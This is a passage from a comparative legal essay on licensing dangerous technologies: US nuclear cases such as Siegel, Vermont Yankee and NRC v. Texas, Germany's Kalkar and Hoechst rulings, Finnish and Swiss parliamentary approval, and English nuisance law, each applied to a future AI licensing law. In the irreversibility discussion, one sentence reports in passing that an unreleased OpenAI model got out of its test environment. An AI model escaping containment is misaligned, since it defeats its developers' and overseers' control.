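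The AEC reasoned that nobody could predict what weapons an enemy would use decades later or design a civilian plant to resist all of them. It also said that defending the country was the military's job and that the whole nation shared the risk of attack. Finally, it said that much of the relevant information was secret, and that what was available was better not discussed at a public hearing.

McGowan (1968) accepted this for the D.C. Circuit in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. He wrote that the Act was "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave an agency without telling it how to proceed. This was deliberate, since President Eisenhower's message recommending the law had warned against trying to anticipate by statute all the problems of an industry that did not yet exist. McGowan concluded that Congress had used "common defense and security" to mean such things as keeping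 nuclear material out of the wrong hands, and "health and safety" to mean protection from industrial accidents. An applicant had to show that the plant was safe from the applicant's own "treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not from attack by a foreign military.

The words of the Act alone hardly settle this, because a bombed reactor would endanger public health just as a badly built one would. The purpose of the law seems to have persuaded McGowan. The AEC had in effect decided that Siegel's requirement would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and Congress had passed the Act to encourage that use. If Congress had passed a law with the same wording to keep reactors out of private hands until someone had proved them safe, Siegel would have had a much better case.

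So a license under a broad statute shows that the agency was satisfied about the dangers it chose to examine. When it licensed a plant near Miami, the agency deliberately did not consider the danger that most worried one resident. Congress can prevent this by listing the dangers an agency must consider. If an AI licensing law mentioned only "public safety", the agency might be free to leave theft of a model by a foreign government to the military.

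Courts today might rule less favorably for the agency in these cases, because they now interpret statutes for themselves, and both Brennan and McGowan gave weight to the AEC's own view of the Act. But much of the Act's breadth comes from its text rather than from deference to the agency. Phrases such as "in the opinion of the Commission" expressly give the decision to the AEC, so a court that interprets them for itself should reach the same conclusion.

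### Congress's choice to try nuclear energy

By the 1970s the industry existed, and opponents were using license proceedings to challenge nuclear power in general. In 1978 the Supreme Court decided two such challenges together, one to the operating license of the Vermont Yankee plant in Vernon, Vermont, and the other to a construction permit for two reactors in Midland, Michigan.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wanted the Vermont proceedings to cover the radioactive waste the plant would produce. The Commission instead dealt with waste in a general rule, which assigned numerical values to the environmental effects of reprocessing fuel and disposing of waste. These values would go into the cost-benefit analysis for each plant. At the hearing on the rule, groups could make statements and submit documents but could not cross-examine witnesses. The D.C. Circuit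 struck down the rule, mainly because it considered these procedures inadequate for such a serious question.

In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Rehnquist (1978) wrote for a 7–0 Court that, except in extremely rare circumstances, courts may not make an agency follow more procedures than the statutes require. He reasoned that if judges did so, their decisions would be unpredictable, and agencies would protect themselves by holding a full trial-type hearing about everything. The Court reversed the lower court's decision but left it free to check whether the evidence supported the agency's rule.

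In the Michigan case, the D.C. Circuit had objected, among other things, that the expert committee's report mentioned "other problems" without explaining them in lay terms. The company had applied seven years before that ruling, and the reports filled books. Rehnquist thought throwing out years of review over one cross-reference "borders on the Kafkaesque". He added that nuclear energy might or might not become a cheap and safe source of power, but "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy", and federal courts could not reopen that choice while reviewing a license.

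Rehnquist's opinion divides responsibility fairly clearly. Congress decided that the country would try nuclear power. State utility commissions made the first judgment about whether a region needed more electricity. The Commission decided whether a particular plant was safe enough and how to run its hearings. Courts checked that the Commission had followed the statutes and had evidence for its decisions.

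Congress had not worked out what would happen to the waste. The Vermont plant alone would produce well over 100 pounds of radioactive waste a year, and much of it would need to be isolated for anywhere from 600 to hundreds of thousands of years. No physical or chemical process could make it less toxic.

### The dispute over spent fuel

Reactor fuel is spent after about four to six years. Operators cool it in a pool for at least five years and then usually move it to dry casks. At first few people worried about storage, because the industry expected to reprocess the fuel. Private reprocessing collapsed in the 1970s, and in 1982 Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which required the Department of Energy to create a permanent underground repository. The government chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, missed a 1998 deadline for taking the waste, and halted the project under President Obama.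 The industry produces 2,000 to 2,400 metric tons of spent fuel a year, and most of it has no permanent storage site.

A private company, Interim Storage Partners, offered to store some of it in Andrews County, Texas, far from any reactor. The county supported the idea, as did Rick Perry when he was governor, but his successor, Greg Abbott, opposed it. In September 2021 the Texas legislature banned the storage of such waste in the state except at reactor sites, and a few days later the NRC issued the company a renewable forty-year license. Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, an oil and gas business with interests nearby, asked the Fifth Circuit to set the license aside.

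The NRC's authority to license this facility was less clear than the AEC's authority to license a breeder reactor. The Justice Department defended it by citing the structure and purposes of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the NRC's longstanding interpretation of the Act. It also argued that the 1982 law had left this authority intact. In August 2023 the Fifth Circuit rejected both arguments. Ho (2023), in *State of Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the 1954 Act did not give the NRC such broad authority over private storage away from reactors. He added that the 1982 law was a comprehensive scheme for nuclear waste and left no room for the NRC's claim. He also invoked the major questions doctrine, and Law Dork, a legal newsletter, criticized this as an example of the doctrine's overuse.

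The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) asked all the judges of the Fifth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that no other circuit agreed with theirs on two questions, who could challenge a license and whether the NRC had the power to issue this one. The Tenth Circuit had disagreed on the first question, and the D.C. Circuit had sided with the NRC on the second in *Bullcreek v. NRC* (2004). According to the legal research site Midpage, however, the D.C. Circuit assumed in *Bullcreek* that the 1954 Act gave the NRC this authority and did not analyze the statute in detail. The case is therefore weaker support than a full ruling on the Act would have been. The Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case against the NRC in 2024.

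### What the Supreme Court decided in 2025

The Supreme Court agreed to consider both questions but answered only the first. On June 18, 2025, it ruled 6–3 for the NRC. According to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the Court held that those who were not parties to a licensing proceeding cannot obtain judicial review of the license under the Hobbs Act, the statute that governs appeals from the NRC.

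Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that only an aggrieved "party" may seek review, and that becoming a party requires either applying for the license or successfully intervening in the proceeding (quoted in Virginia Lawyers Weekly, *Texas can’t go to court to block nuclear storage site, justices rule*, 2025). Neither Texas nor Fasken was a party, because Texas had only sent comments and the NRC had denied Fasken's request to intervene.

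The Fifth Circuit had relied on its own exception, which let even a non-party sue if an agency had acted beyond its powers. The Supreme Court rejected this too, holding that such a suit is unavailable where a statute already provides an adequate route to court or some other route exists. Fasken had such a route because it could appeal the NRC's refusal to let it intervene. It did so in the D.C. Circuit and lost.

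Kavanaugh stated that the Court did "not decide the underlying statutory dispute" over the NRC's authority, as E&E News' *Supreme Court upholds license for nuclear fuel storage facility* reported. Yet he spent nearly a third of his opinion defending the NRC's authority to license the storage of spent fuel, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025). That defense is dicta, meaning it was not necessary to the decision and does not bind other courts. The law firm Pillsbury called the opinion a "convincing roadmap" for rejecting challenges to that authority. Five other justices joined the opinion, so a future challenger who did become a party would probably lose, but the question is formally open.

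Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He would have heard the challengers' case because the waste put them at risk and they had taken part in the NRC's proceedings. He would then have ruled for them because, in his view, federal law allows temporary storage of spent fuel only at a reactor or at a facility the federal government owns, and the Texas site was neither.

Later rulings have not resolved the matter. On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court vacated a Fifth Circuit judgment in a companion case about a similar site that Holtec planned in New Mexico, and sent it back for reconsideration, according to SCOTUSblog's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Fasken Land and Minerals, Ltd*. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the Texas challenge on September 22 in *State of Texas v. NRC* (2025). The judges insisted that they had "faithfully applied circuit precedent" and said the Supreme Court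 required the dismissal.

The Texas license therefore survived without a binding decision that the NRC had the power to grant it. This can happen whenever a law limits who may sue and objectors fail to become parties in time. An AI licensing law with similar wording would raise the same issue. A company that applied for a license could go to court, while neighbors, competitors and state governments might first have to win admission to the agency's proceedings.

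### When Congress has not made the choice

Perhaps a license was enough for nuclear power because Congress had already decided that nuclear power should exist. This explanation fits the reactor cases well. Congress never voted on the site near Detroit or on breeder reactors as such, but it had created a special license for research and development reactors and told the AEC to regulate them as lightly as safety and security allowed. It had therefore already accepted the risk of unproven designs.

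As a statement of US law, though, the conclusion goes too far. Rehnquist mentioned Congress's choice to keep judges out of energy policy, and none of these opinions held that a license is invalid unless the legislature has first endorsed the activity. (Germany's Constitutional Court considered a question closer to that one, also in a case about a breeder reactor.) US drug law requires no such endorsement, since Congress takes no position on whether a given new drug should exist.

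Congress's endorsement mattered for a different reason. Through it, Congress told the agency what to do when the evidence was inconclusive. Nobody knew in 1956 whether the breeder reactor would be safe. The AEC let construction begin, and the Court allowed it, because Congress meant the law to get reactors built and find out whether they were safe. Siegel lost for much the same reason. An agency licensing frontier models would face this uncertainty in nearly every application, so Congress would need to say whether doubt counts for or against the applicant. If Congress didn't, the agency would make the most important decision itself.

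A broad statute is also limited by its subject. A town that requires a license to keep venomous snakes can apply the rule to a species discovered last year, but it can't apply it to drones, however dangerous they are. The Atomic Energy Act similarly covers facilities that use or produce nuclear material, so it reached reactor designs that nobody had thought of in 1954. Spent fuel is a harder case. The material is nuclear, but Congress didn't have private storage far from a reactor in mind when it passed the Act, and it later passed a separate law about waste. A later, more specific statute can narrow a broad one, or at least give opponents of a license a respectable argument that it has.

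When no legislature has considered a technology, there is no prohibition to lift and no legislative choice for courts to respect. People may use the technology because nobody has forbidden it, but Congress's silence is not a decision that the risk is worth taking. The ban on private nuclear reactors came before the private industry, whereas AI companies built their industry first, so a licensing law would have to impose a ban on an existing business.

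The nuclear cases are therefore good precedents for a new AI statute whose broad terms could cover training methods not yet invented. They give almost no support to an agency that wants to license AI under a law about something else. Such an agency would have neither the ban that made the AEC's permission necessary nor anything like the Joint Committee, which knew what the AEC was doing and did not object.

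## When must the legislature itself approve a dangerous technology?

US courts upheld nuclear licenses without requiring Congress to have considered the particular kind of reactor. German courts have twice heard the argument that the legislature must first consider the particular technology, once about a breeder reactor and once about a plant for making insulin with genetically modified bacteria, and they reached opposite conclusions. Finland, Switzerland and several US states passed statutes that required a license but also gave the legislature, and sometimes the voters, a say on individual projects.

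### The German rule on essential matters

Under the essentiality doctrine, a German legislature must itself decide matters essential to people's basic rights. The doctrine grew out of an older rule that the state needs a statute to interfere with a citizen's liberty or property. During the 1970s, the Federal Constitutional Court extended it to areas that officials had long run by internal orders. In December 1977, for example, it held that the legislature, not the education ministry, had to decide whether schools would teach sex education.

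The leading case on technology is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The Court asked whether the matter needed a statute and, if so, whether the legislature had settled the essential points itself or left them to officials. Both answers depend on the subject and on how deeply the regulation affects basic rights.

Germany's requirement that the legislature decide the essential points resembles the US nondelegation doctrine but is stricter. A US court may accept a standard as loose as "public interest", while a German court asks whether the legislature decided the important part. The German requirement is also based largely on concern for the people whose rights are at stake, whereas the US doctrine protects Congress's exclusive power to make law.

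### The breeder reactor at Kalkar

In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. A local administrative court rejected the claim, but the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia doubted whether the law behind the permit was constitutional and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

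Under section 7 of that law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, nobody may build or run a nuclear plant without a license, and the authorities may grant one only if the applicant has taken every precaution necessary in light of existing science and technology. According to the abstract of *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the higher court found that section 7 violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, but only insofar as it let officials license fast breeders. The court feared that an economy running on the plutonium these reactors produce would endanger the public and lead the state to restrict citizens' freedoms. It thought that parliament had to make such a choice itself and had never clearly done so.

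According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of the arguments, the federal government replied that the lower court had applied the essentiality doctrine too broadly and misjudged where breeder technology would lead.

The Constitutional Court accepted much of the lower court's reasoning but not its conclusion. It agreed that the decision whether to permit nuclear energy was essential, because of its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. Only the legislature could make that decision and set the rules for licensing reactors. But parliament had already done both in the Atomic Energy Act, and its decision included fast breeders. It did not have to add a clause accepting the particular risks of a breeder.

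The Court also rejected the idea that parliament must make every important decision. The German constitution gives some far-reaching political decisions to others. For example, the chancellor sets the general guidelines of policy, and the president can dissolve parliament in some circumstances. The executive does not lack democratic legitimacy just because voters directly elect only the members of parliament.

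I would rely least on the Court's argument about the reactor's purpose if a later court had to apply it to something larger. The Court accepted that parliament had not yet examined breeder technology and its consequences, such as the waste, because Kalkar was only a prototype. Building it did not commit the country to breeders on an industrial scale, and would help the legislature prepare for that decision, which the Court did not expect before the 1990s. This reasoning makes sense for a prototype that a government can shut down and abandon, but it is weaker for a technology whose first working example is already the finished product.

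### Residual risk and the duty to look again

The farmer also argued that section 7 was too vague and failed to protect life and health. The Court responded by comparing three ways a statute can set a safety standard without specifying numbers, and its explanation is still a good one.

If a law refers to generally recognized technical rules, officials only have to find out what most practicing engineers accept, but the standard lags behind new technology. A law that refers to the state of the art doesn't require general acceptance, but officials then face harder questions of fact. Section 7 goes further and refers to existing scientific knowledge. If science shows that a precaution is necessary and engineers can't yet provide it, the authorities must refuse the license.

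The Federal Constitutional Court thought that rigid limits would make people less safe, because the law would stay the same while knowledge advanced. It called the open wording a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and counted it in the statute's favor, though a critic of delegation would see it as a flaw.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after every necessary precaution. The Court held that section 7 forbids a license if damage is expected, but allows one even if nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. Requiring complete certainty would rule out almost any licensed technology. The acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm gets worse. Beyond what the Court called the threshold of practical reason, some uncertainty is unavoidable, and all citizens must bear it.

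The Court left it to the executive to assess these risks, because it considered the executive better equipped to keep adjusting the assessment. But it gave parliament a continuing duty: the constitution may require parliament to reconsider its decision if new and unforeseen developments call the basis for it into question. The Court left it mainly to the political branches to judge when this has happened, so the duty is hard to enforce.

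Four months after the Constitutional Court ruled that the Kalkar reactor didn't need parliamentary approval, Germany's parliament reconsidered the matter. In December 1978, it debated the reactor together with a proposal for a commission of inquiry (Deutscher Bundestag, 1978). It let construction continue but reserved for itself the political decision on whether the reactor could run. It gave its approval in December 1982 by lifting that reservation.

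The SNR-300 fast breeder reactor at Kalkar never got its operating license. The builders finished it in 1985, but Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* recounts that the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia, the state in charge of licensing, had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991. The case shows that a licensing authority can be more cautious than a legislature.

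A legislature that changes a law may owe something to people who relied on the old one. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany's parliament set fixed closing dates for the country's reactors. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) found the dates unreasonable in one respect, because they kept two companies from generating substantial amounts of electricity that a 2002 law had allotted to them.

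### The insulin plant without a statute

In the 1980s the chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt. The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany* describes a $40 million project in three stages. The first would produce the biomass, the second would extract an insulin precursor from it, and the third would make the insulin. Hoechst received permission for the second stage, but the state administrator's office then reversed itself. The company's chairman called the setback "terrifying" and "ridiculous".

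Germany had no law on genetic engineering. The government had dropped the idea of a statute in 1981, and its 1978 safety guidelines bound only state institutions. The authorities therefore handled production plants under the Federal Immission Control Act, a general law on pollution from industrial installations. They lacked the expertise for this and, according to a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, referred every question of biological safety to a biological safety commission. The commission had no defined role in licensing, yet it repeatedly acted as the highest authority on the subject. The paper gives the Hoechst permit as its example.

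On November 6, 1989, the Higher Administrative Court of the West German state of Hesse ruled for a group of citizens and stopped construction of a gene technology plant. The court held that a license under the pollution law was not enough, and that nobody could build or run such a plant as long as "the Parliament does not specifically allow the use of gene technology" (Los Angeles Times, *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*).

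The Hesse court's ruling goes well beyond Kalkar. In Kalkar, a statute already prohibited reactors without a license, and the Constitutional Court asked whether that statute was specific enough. The Hesse court found no statute about the technology and, citing the state's duty to protect life and health, treated the gap as a prohibition. This reversed the usual rule that whatever the law does not prohibit is allowed.

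That was the main complaint in the dispute, which Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues (1993) describe in *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik*, a study for parliament's office of technology assessment. Two of the critics, Vitzthum and Geddert-Steinacher, argued that the order reversed the presumption of liberty. They wrote that a company does not have to justify exercising its basic rights, but the state has to justify stopping it. They would have weighed the rights of researchers and companies against those of the people at risk.

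Critics also complained that the court had treated risk too crudely. Scientists at the time disagreed sharply about releasing modified organisms into the environment. But Gloede and colleagues report that even those most worried about unforeseen interactions between genes rarely considered closed-system work with well-studied safety strains of bacteria uncontrollable. A rule that bans the whole technology until parliament acts treats environmental release and closed-system work alike.

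Winter and his colleagues defended the order's radicalism because it meant society no longer had to accept technical progress automatically and could insist on a joint decision first. Other courts and most scholars did not follow the order, so it is poor authority even in Germany.

The Hesse order still had a considerable practical effect. Industry and researchers had resisted a statute for years, but they changed their minds because of the order, trouble with licenses under the pollution law, and the preparation of two European directives. The Genetic Engineering Act completed its passage on May 11, 1990, and took effect on July 1, less than eight months after the order. Gloede and colleagues write that such a long and disputed law had rarely gone through parliament so fast. Parliament already had drafts from the late 1970s and a 1987 inquiry report available.

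I think the legislature acted quickly largely because of who suffered from the lack of a law. When an activity is lawful unless a statute forbids it, the people at risk have to persuade the legislature to act, and companies can carry on in the meantime. The Hesse order instead made Hoechst wait for a law. This supports writing a default prohibition into a statute more than it supports letting judges invent one, because a court can't easily tell which new technologies deserve it.

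The Act divides work with modified organisms into four safety levels. Research at the lowest level needs only advance notice to the authorities. A commercial plant at any level needs a license, as does a release into the environment. Some commercial projects also require a public hearing.

Parliament also wrote two purposes into the law's first section, to protect people and the environment from the dangers of genetic engineering and to promote the technology. Environmental groups wanted the second one removed. They pointed out that traffic laws did not list promoting the car industry as a purpose, and that the Atomic Energy Act was the only other German protective law with such a clause. Legal scholars came to agree that protection takes priority, but supporters of the clause still hoped it would keep officials from applying the licensing rules too strictly. Hoechst's plant finally went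 into production at the end of the 1990s.

### Finland's vote before the license

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 required a parliamentary vote on every large nuclear project. Before a company could apply for a construction license, the government had to issue a "decision-in-principle" that the project was in line with the overall good of society. The host municipality had to agree, and the radiation safety authority, STUK, gave a preliminary safety assessment. Parliament could then uphold or reverse the decision but not amend it. The government granted the construction and operating licenses later.

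Parliament's vote could stop a project. In September 1993, parliament reversed the government's approval of a fifth reactor by 107 votes to 90. In May 2002 it approved one by 107 to 92, and the Green League left the government over the decision. That reactor, Olkiluoto 3, began regular production in 2023, about two decades after the vote. Parliament approved two more reactors in 2010, but neither was built.

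An early vote helps reduce the pressure that money already spent puts on the regulator, a problem Justice Douglas saw in the American breeder case. Finnish companies had spent little by the time parliament decided, so a refusal would have wasted little money. The drawback is that members vote before the detailed safety case exists. They can judge whether the country wants more nuclear power, but they have to trust STUK to examine the safety case later.

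Germany's lower court thought the constitution might require a vote of parliament. In Finland, by contrast, parliament's power to confirm these decisions departed from the constitutional rules of the time. This was partly why the 1987 Act had to go through the procedure for constitutional amendments, according to Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 26/2026 vp* (2026), an opinion by the Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee.

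Finland is giving up its parliamentary vote on nuclear plants. Under a new Nuclear Energy Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, the government will make the decision-in-principle and send it to parliament as a report. For plants of up to 50 megawatts of heat output, the economics ministry will decide alone, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. The decision-in-principle will also become more general, since the nuclear safety regulator, STUK, will examine the site and the reactor design separately.

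The committee that handled the bill argued in Talousvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026) that parliament keeps control in another way, by setting the conditions for acceptable nuclear power in the Act itself. It also stressed the role of the municipality, which must still consent before a construction license is granted and can block a plant through its control of local planning.

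Johannes Yrttiaho, a Left Alliance member, argued for keeping the vote. In *Vastalause*, a dissent to the committee's report, Yrttiaho (2026) objected that the key decision would now come before the environmental impact assessment and without the consent of the people living nearby. He called the 50-megawatt limit largely arbitrary, because every fission plant carries nuclear risks. Yrttiaho had also sat on the Constitutional Law Committee when it found the change constitutional, but this doesn't contradict his dissent, since a constitution can permit an arrangement that a legislator still thinks undemocratic.

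The Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, passed the law by 126 votes to 61 on June 17, 2026 (Eduskunta, *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp*, 2026). Not all 61 votes against it can be read as support for parliamentary control of reactors. The bill had become entangled with a plan to lift Finland's ban on nuclear explosives, and a Social Democratic speaker told parliament that his party would otherwise have found it acceptable.

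Finland's constitutional committee, the Perustuslakivaliokunta, accepted that ministers could approve a reactor, but it was much stricter about other parts of the bill. It objected that the rules on surveillance outside the plant's grounds were too vague, and that STUK's power to issue binding regulations was too broad where it might affect people's privacy and freedom of movement. The bill could pass by the ordinary procedure only if both were changed. This approach is close to the German doctrine, in which effects on rights matter more than the size of the project.

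Estonia moved the other way in the same month. While considering the country's first nuclear energy law, its parliament added a requirement that parliament approve any nuclear power plant before it is built, according to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*. The bill passed by 63 votes to 10. Finland has decades of experience with reactors and Estonia has none, which may explain some of the difference.

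### Switzerland's general license

The Swiss system also gives voters a possible veto. It began with a popular initiative that opponents of nuclear plants submitted in May 1976. The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «zur Wahrung der Volksrechte und der Sicherheit»* (1978) put the initiative to a national vote. The initiative would have required the consent of voters in the host municipality, its neighbors and every canton within 30 kilometers of a plant. In February 1979, 51.2% of voters rejected it.

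The government had meanwhile proposed a milder change, in Bundesblatt's *Botschaft über die Ergänzung des Atomgesetzes* (1977). Voters accepted the resulting law in May 1979. It created the general license, which required parliament's approval. A project needed this license before it could apply for a construction license.

The Nuclear Energy Act of 2003 kept this first step and opened it to a referendum. The government grants the general license, parliament approves or rejects it, and if 50,000 citizens sign a petition within 100 days, parliament's approval goes to a national vote. The license specifies the holder, the site, the purpose and the main features of the project. Nobody has a legal right to one, even after meeting all the conditions. Construction and operating licenses come afterwards and cover the technical details. Installations with a low hazard potential don't need a general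 license.

No new nuclear plant has been through the whole process. Companies applied for general licenses for three plants in 2008, but the government suspended the applications after Fukushima. In 2017 voters approved an energy law that bans new general licenses for nuclear plants, and in August 2025 the government asked parliament to lift the ban. The first project to go through the whole process will probably be a permanent repository for radioactive waste. The application for it arrived in November 2024.

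### US states and the limits of federal law

Congress has combined a legislative vote with an agency license. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a state could object to the site chosen for a waste repository, and the project could continue only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Nevada objected to Yucca Mountain in April 2002. The House voted 306 to 117 and the Senate 60 to 39 to override the objection, and the president signed the resolution that July. The Department of Energy still needed a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it never received.

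In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote of one house, but must pass a measure through both houses and present it to the president. A law that let Congress reverse an agency's AI licenses through a procedure like Finland's would therefore be unconstitutional. A law that kept licenses from taking effect until Congress passed another statute would avoid that problem.

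States have more freedom to set their own procedures but less freedom to regulate the technology itself. Hawaii's constitution forbids building a nuclear power plant without a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature, and Vermont has required its legislature's approval for new plants since 1975. In 1976, California took a less direct approach, banning new plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The commission had to report that finding to the legislature, and either house could reject it within 100 legislative days.

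Two utilities argued that federal law overrode California's ban on new nuclear plants. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Justice White wrote that the federal government had taken over nuclear safety regulation but had left states their traditional authority over the need for power plants and their cost. A ban on safety grounds would therefore have been invalid. California said its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, and the Court accepted this without looking for a hidden motive. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, would have let states refuse nuclear plants for safety reasons too.

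Vermont tested the limits of the argument. Its one nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, had a federal license until March 2012. In 2006 the legislature passed Act 160, which barred the state's utility board from letting the plant run past that date unless the legislature first voted in favor. An earlier law, Act 74, required a similar vote for storing additional spent fuel. In 2010 the state senate voted 26 to 4 against letting the plant continue. In March 2011 the NRC renewed the plant's license for twenty years anyway, and the plant's owner, Entergy, sued.

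In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit held that federal law overrode both acts. Vermont offered economic reasons of the kind that had worked for California, but the court concluded from the legislative record that the real concern was radiation. Legislators and their advisers had talked about safety repeatedly, and some had warned colleagues to use another word for it. The design of Act 160 also weakened Vermont's case, because the legislature could have closed the plant by never holding a vote, whereas a utility board has to give reasons that a court can check. Two weeks after the decision, Entergy announced that it would close the plant because it was losing money.

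These rulings rest on a federal statute that preempted state regulation of nuclear safety. No federal law does this for AI, so a state that required its legislature to approve AI models would not face the same objection today. It might if Congress passed an AI licensing law without addressing state authority.

### What brought the legislature in

| Place | What the legislature had to approve | Main trigger |
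|---|---|---|
| Germany (Kalkar) | a general law on nuclear energy | effect on basic rights |
| Hesse (Hoechst) | a law on genetic engineering specifically | a new risk to life and health |
| Finland, until 2027 | each large nuclear facility | scale and importance to society |
| Switzerland | each facility that is not low-hazard | hazard and public consent |
| California | a finding that waste disposal was possible | lasting waste and its cost |
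| Vermont | continued operation of one plant | safety, despite the stated reasons |

Novelty alone was rarely enough to require the legislature's approval. The Hesse court came closest to treating it as decisive, but other German courts declined to follow. A rule based on novelty alone would be impractical, because nearly every product is new in some respect and a legislature that had to vote on each one would have little time for other work.

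Scale is easier to put into a statute. Finland's old law required a decision-in-principle for reactors above 50 megawatts of heat output, and the new one uses the same figure to divide cases between the government and the ministry. Yrttiaho is right that such a line is somewhat arbitrary, but a company can tell in advance which side a project falls on. A threshold of computing power for AI training is similarly clear and similarly arbitrary, but developers also keep learning to do more with less computing power.

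Irreversibility seems to me the best reason to require a specific vote, though none of these systems relies on it alone. The Constitutional Court accepted that parliament had not specifically addressed breeder reactors because a prototype left the larger decision open. California wanted a solution for nuclear waste before it got more plants that produced it. On this reasoning, an agency could license an experimental AI model that stays inside a company, but the legislature would decide whether anyone may publish the weights of the most capable models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. This distinction depends on the company's security because a model, unlike a prototype reactor, can get out of its test environment, as OpenAI's unreleased model did.

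The number of decisions also matters. Finland's parliament voted on nuclear projects only a handful of times in almost forty years, and each vote followed months of debate. Leading AI companies release new models every few months. A legislature could not debate each one that thoroughly, and voting without such debate would add little but delay. The German Genetic Engineering Act is probably the more useful model, because parliament decided which categories of work could go ahead and under what conditions, and left individual cases to officials.

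## What legal protection does a statute give that a license does not?

Two kinds of lawsuit can threaten a license holder. People harmed by the activity can sue the company for damages or for an order to stop. Opponents can sue the agency to have the license canceled. Both suits are harder to win when the legislature has approved the activity itself, but for different reasons, and a statute can block one without blocking the other.

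English courts have addressed the first kind of claim, private nuisance, in some detail, mostly in cases about smells and noise. Private nuisance means unduly interfering with a neighbor's use and enjoyment of land. The neighbor usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, and public benefit is no defense. An official approval is therefore often a company's best defense, and the courts have had to decide how much protection it gives.

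### A refinery with an act of Parliament

In 1965 Gulf Oil obtained an act of Parliament that let it acquire land for a refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. A resident, Mrs. Allen, later sued over the smell, noise and vibration. In 1981 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining Ltd* that authority to build a refinery included authority to refine oil, and that neighbors could not sue over the unavoidable results. Lawyers call this the defense of statutory authority. Something that would otherwise be a wrong is lawful if Parliament has authorized it.

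Lord Wilberforce limited the defense to the nuisance that any refinery on that site would inevitably cause, however carefully it was designed and run. Gulf had to prove that the nuisance was inevitable, and Mrs. Allen could still sue over any nuisance beyond that.

Judges have differed on how much a company must spend before harm counts as inevitable. In a 1930 case, Viscount Dunedin took into account the state of scientific knowledge and a common-sense view of what was practical and affordable. In *Allen*, Lord Edmund-Davies wanted proof that the nuisance was unavoidable whatever the expense. *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd* (Reed and Hodge, 2024), the current leading statement of the law, gives the more lenient version.

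That case concerned a sewage company with around 100 outfalls into a canal. Some released foul water when the sewers were overloaded, which better infrastructure would have prevented. The UK Supreme Court held that the canal's owner could sue. Reed and Hodge explained that courts presume Parliament does not use general wording to remove basic rights, including the peaceful enjoyment of property and access to a court. A statute therefore protects a company from such a suit only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. The lack of compensation for neighbors in a statute counts against the company, though Gulf won without a compensation clause.

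### Why planning permission is not enough

Dr. Wheeler and his wife lived in a farmhouse in the Mendip Hills. The farm next door got planning permission for two buildings that would hold about 800 pigs. One was 36 feet from the Wheelers' holiday cottages, and some of their guests left early.

In *Wheeler and another v JJ Saunders Ltd and others* (Estates Gazette), Lord Justice Staughton of the Court of Appeal accepted that the smell from a pig farm was bound to follow from what the council had approved, and that the farm would have been immune if a statute had authorized the buildings. The farm had only planning permission, so it lost and could no longer keep pigs in them. Parliament can abolish private rights, but a council has only the powers Parliament delegates to it, and Staughton did not think it self-evident that these included a power to abolish the Wheelers' rights.

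Lord Justice Peter Gibson added that objectors cannot appeal against planning permission and have only a limited chance of judicial review. This can't be the whole explanation, because an act of Parliament is even harder to challenge. Another judge remarked during the argument that Parliament "cannot be irrational". The better reason is that courts presume Parliament weighed the neighbors' interests when it approved a particular project, but have no similar ground to presume that it meant every council decision to have the same effect.

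For some years large developments seemed to be an exception. A judge had dismissed a claim about trucks driving to a 24-hour port at Chatham, holding that planning permission had changed the character of the neighborhood. What counts as a nuisance depends partly on where it happens, so residents had to put up with more once the area became a port district.

The UK Supreme Court (2014) rejected this approach in *Coventry v Lawrence*, a case about noise from a speedway stadium and a motocross track. Lord Neuberger thought it paradoxical that the more unpleasant a development was likely to be, the harder it would be for neighbors to sue. He wrote that planning permission removes only "a bar to the use imposed by planning law". A planning authority may assume that neighbors can enforce their own rights in court, so its approval does not decide what those rights are. The permission can still be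 useful evidence. For example, if the planners allowed noise after 8:30 a.m., a judge may take that as a starting point. The neighbors won back their injunction, but Matrix Legal Support Service (2014) reported in *New Judgment* that it remained suspended because they had not yet rebuilt their house after a fire.

### A detailed permit and an unexpected problem

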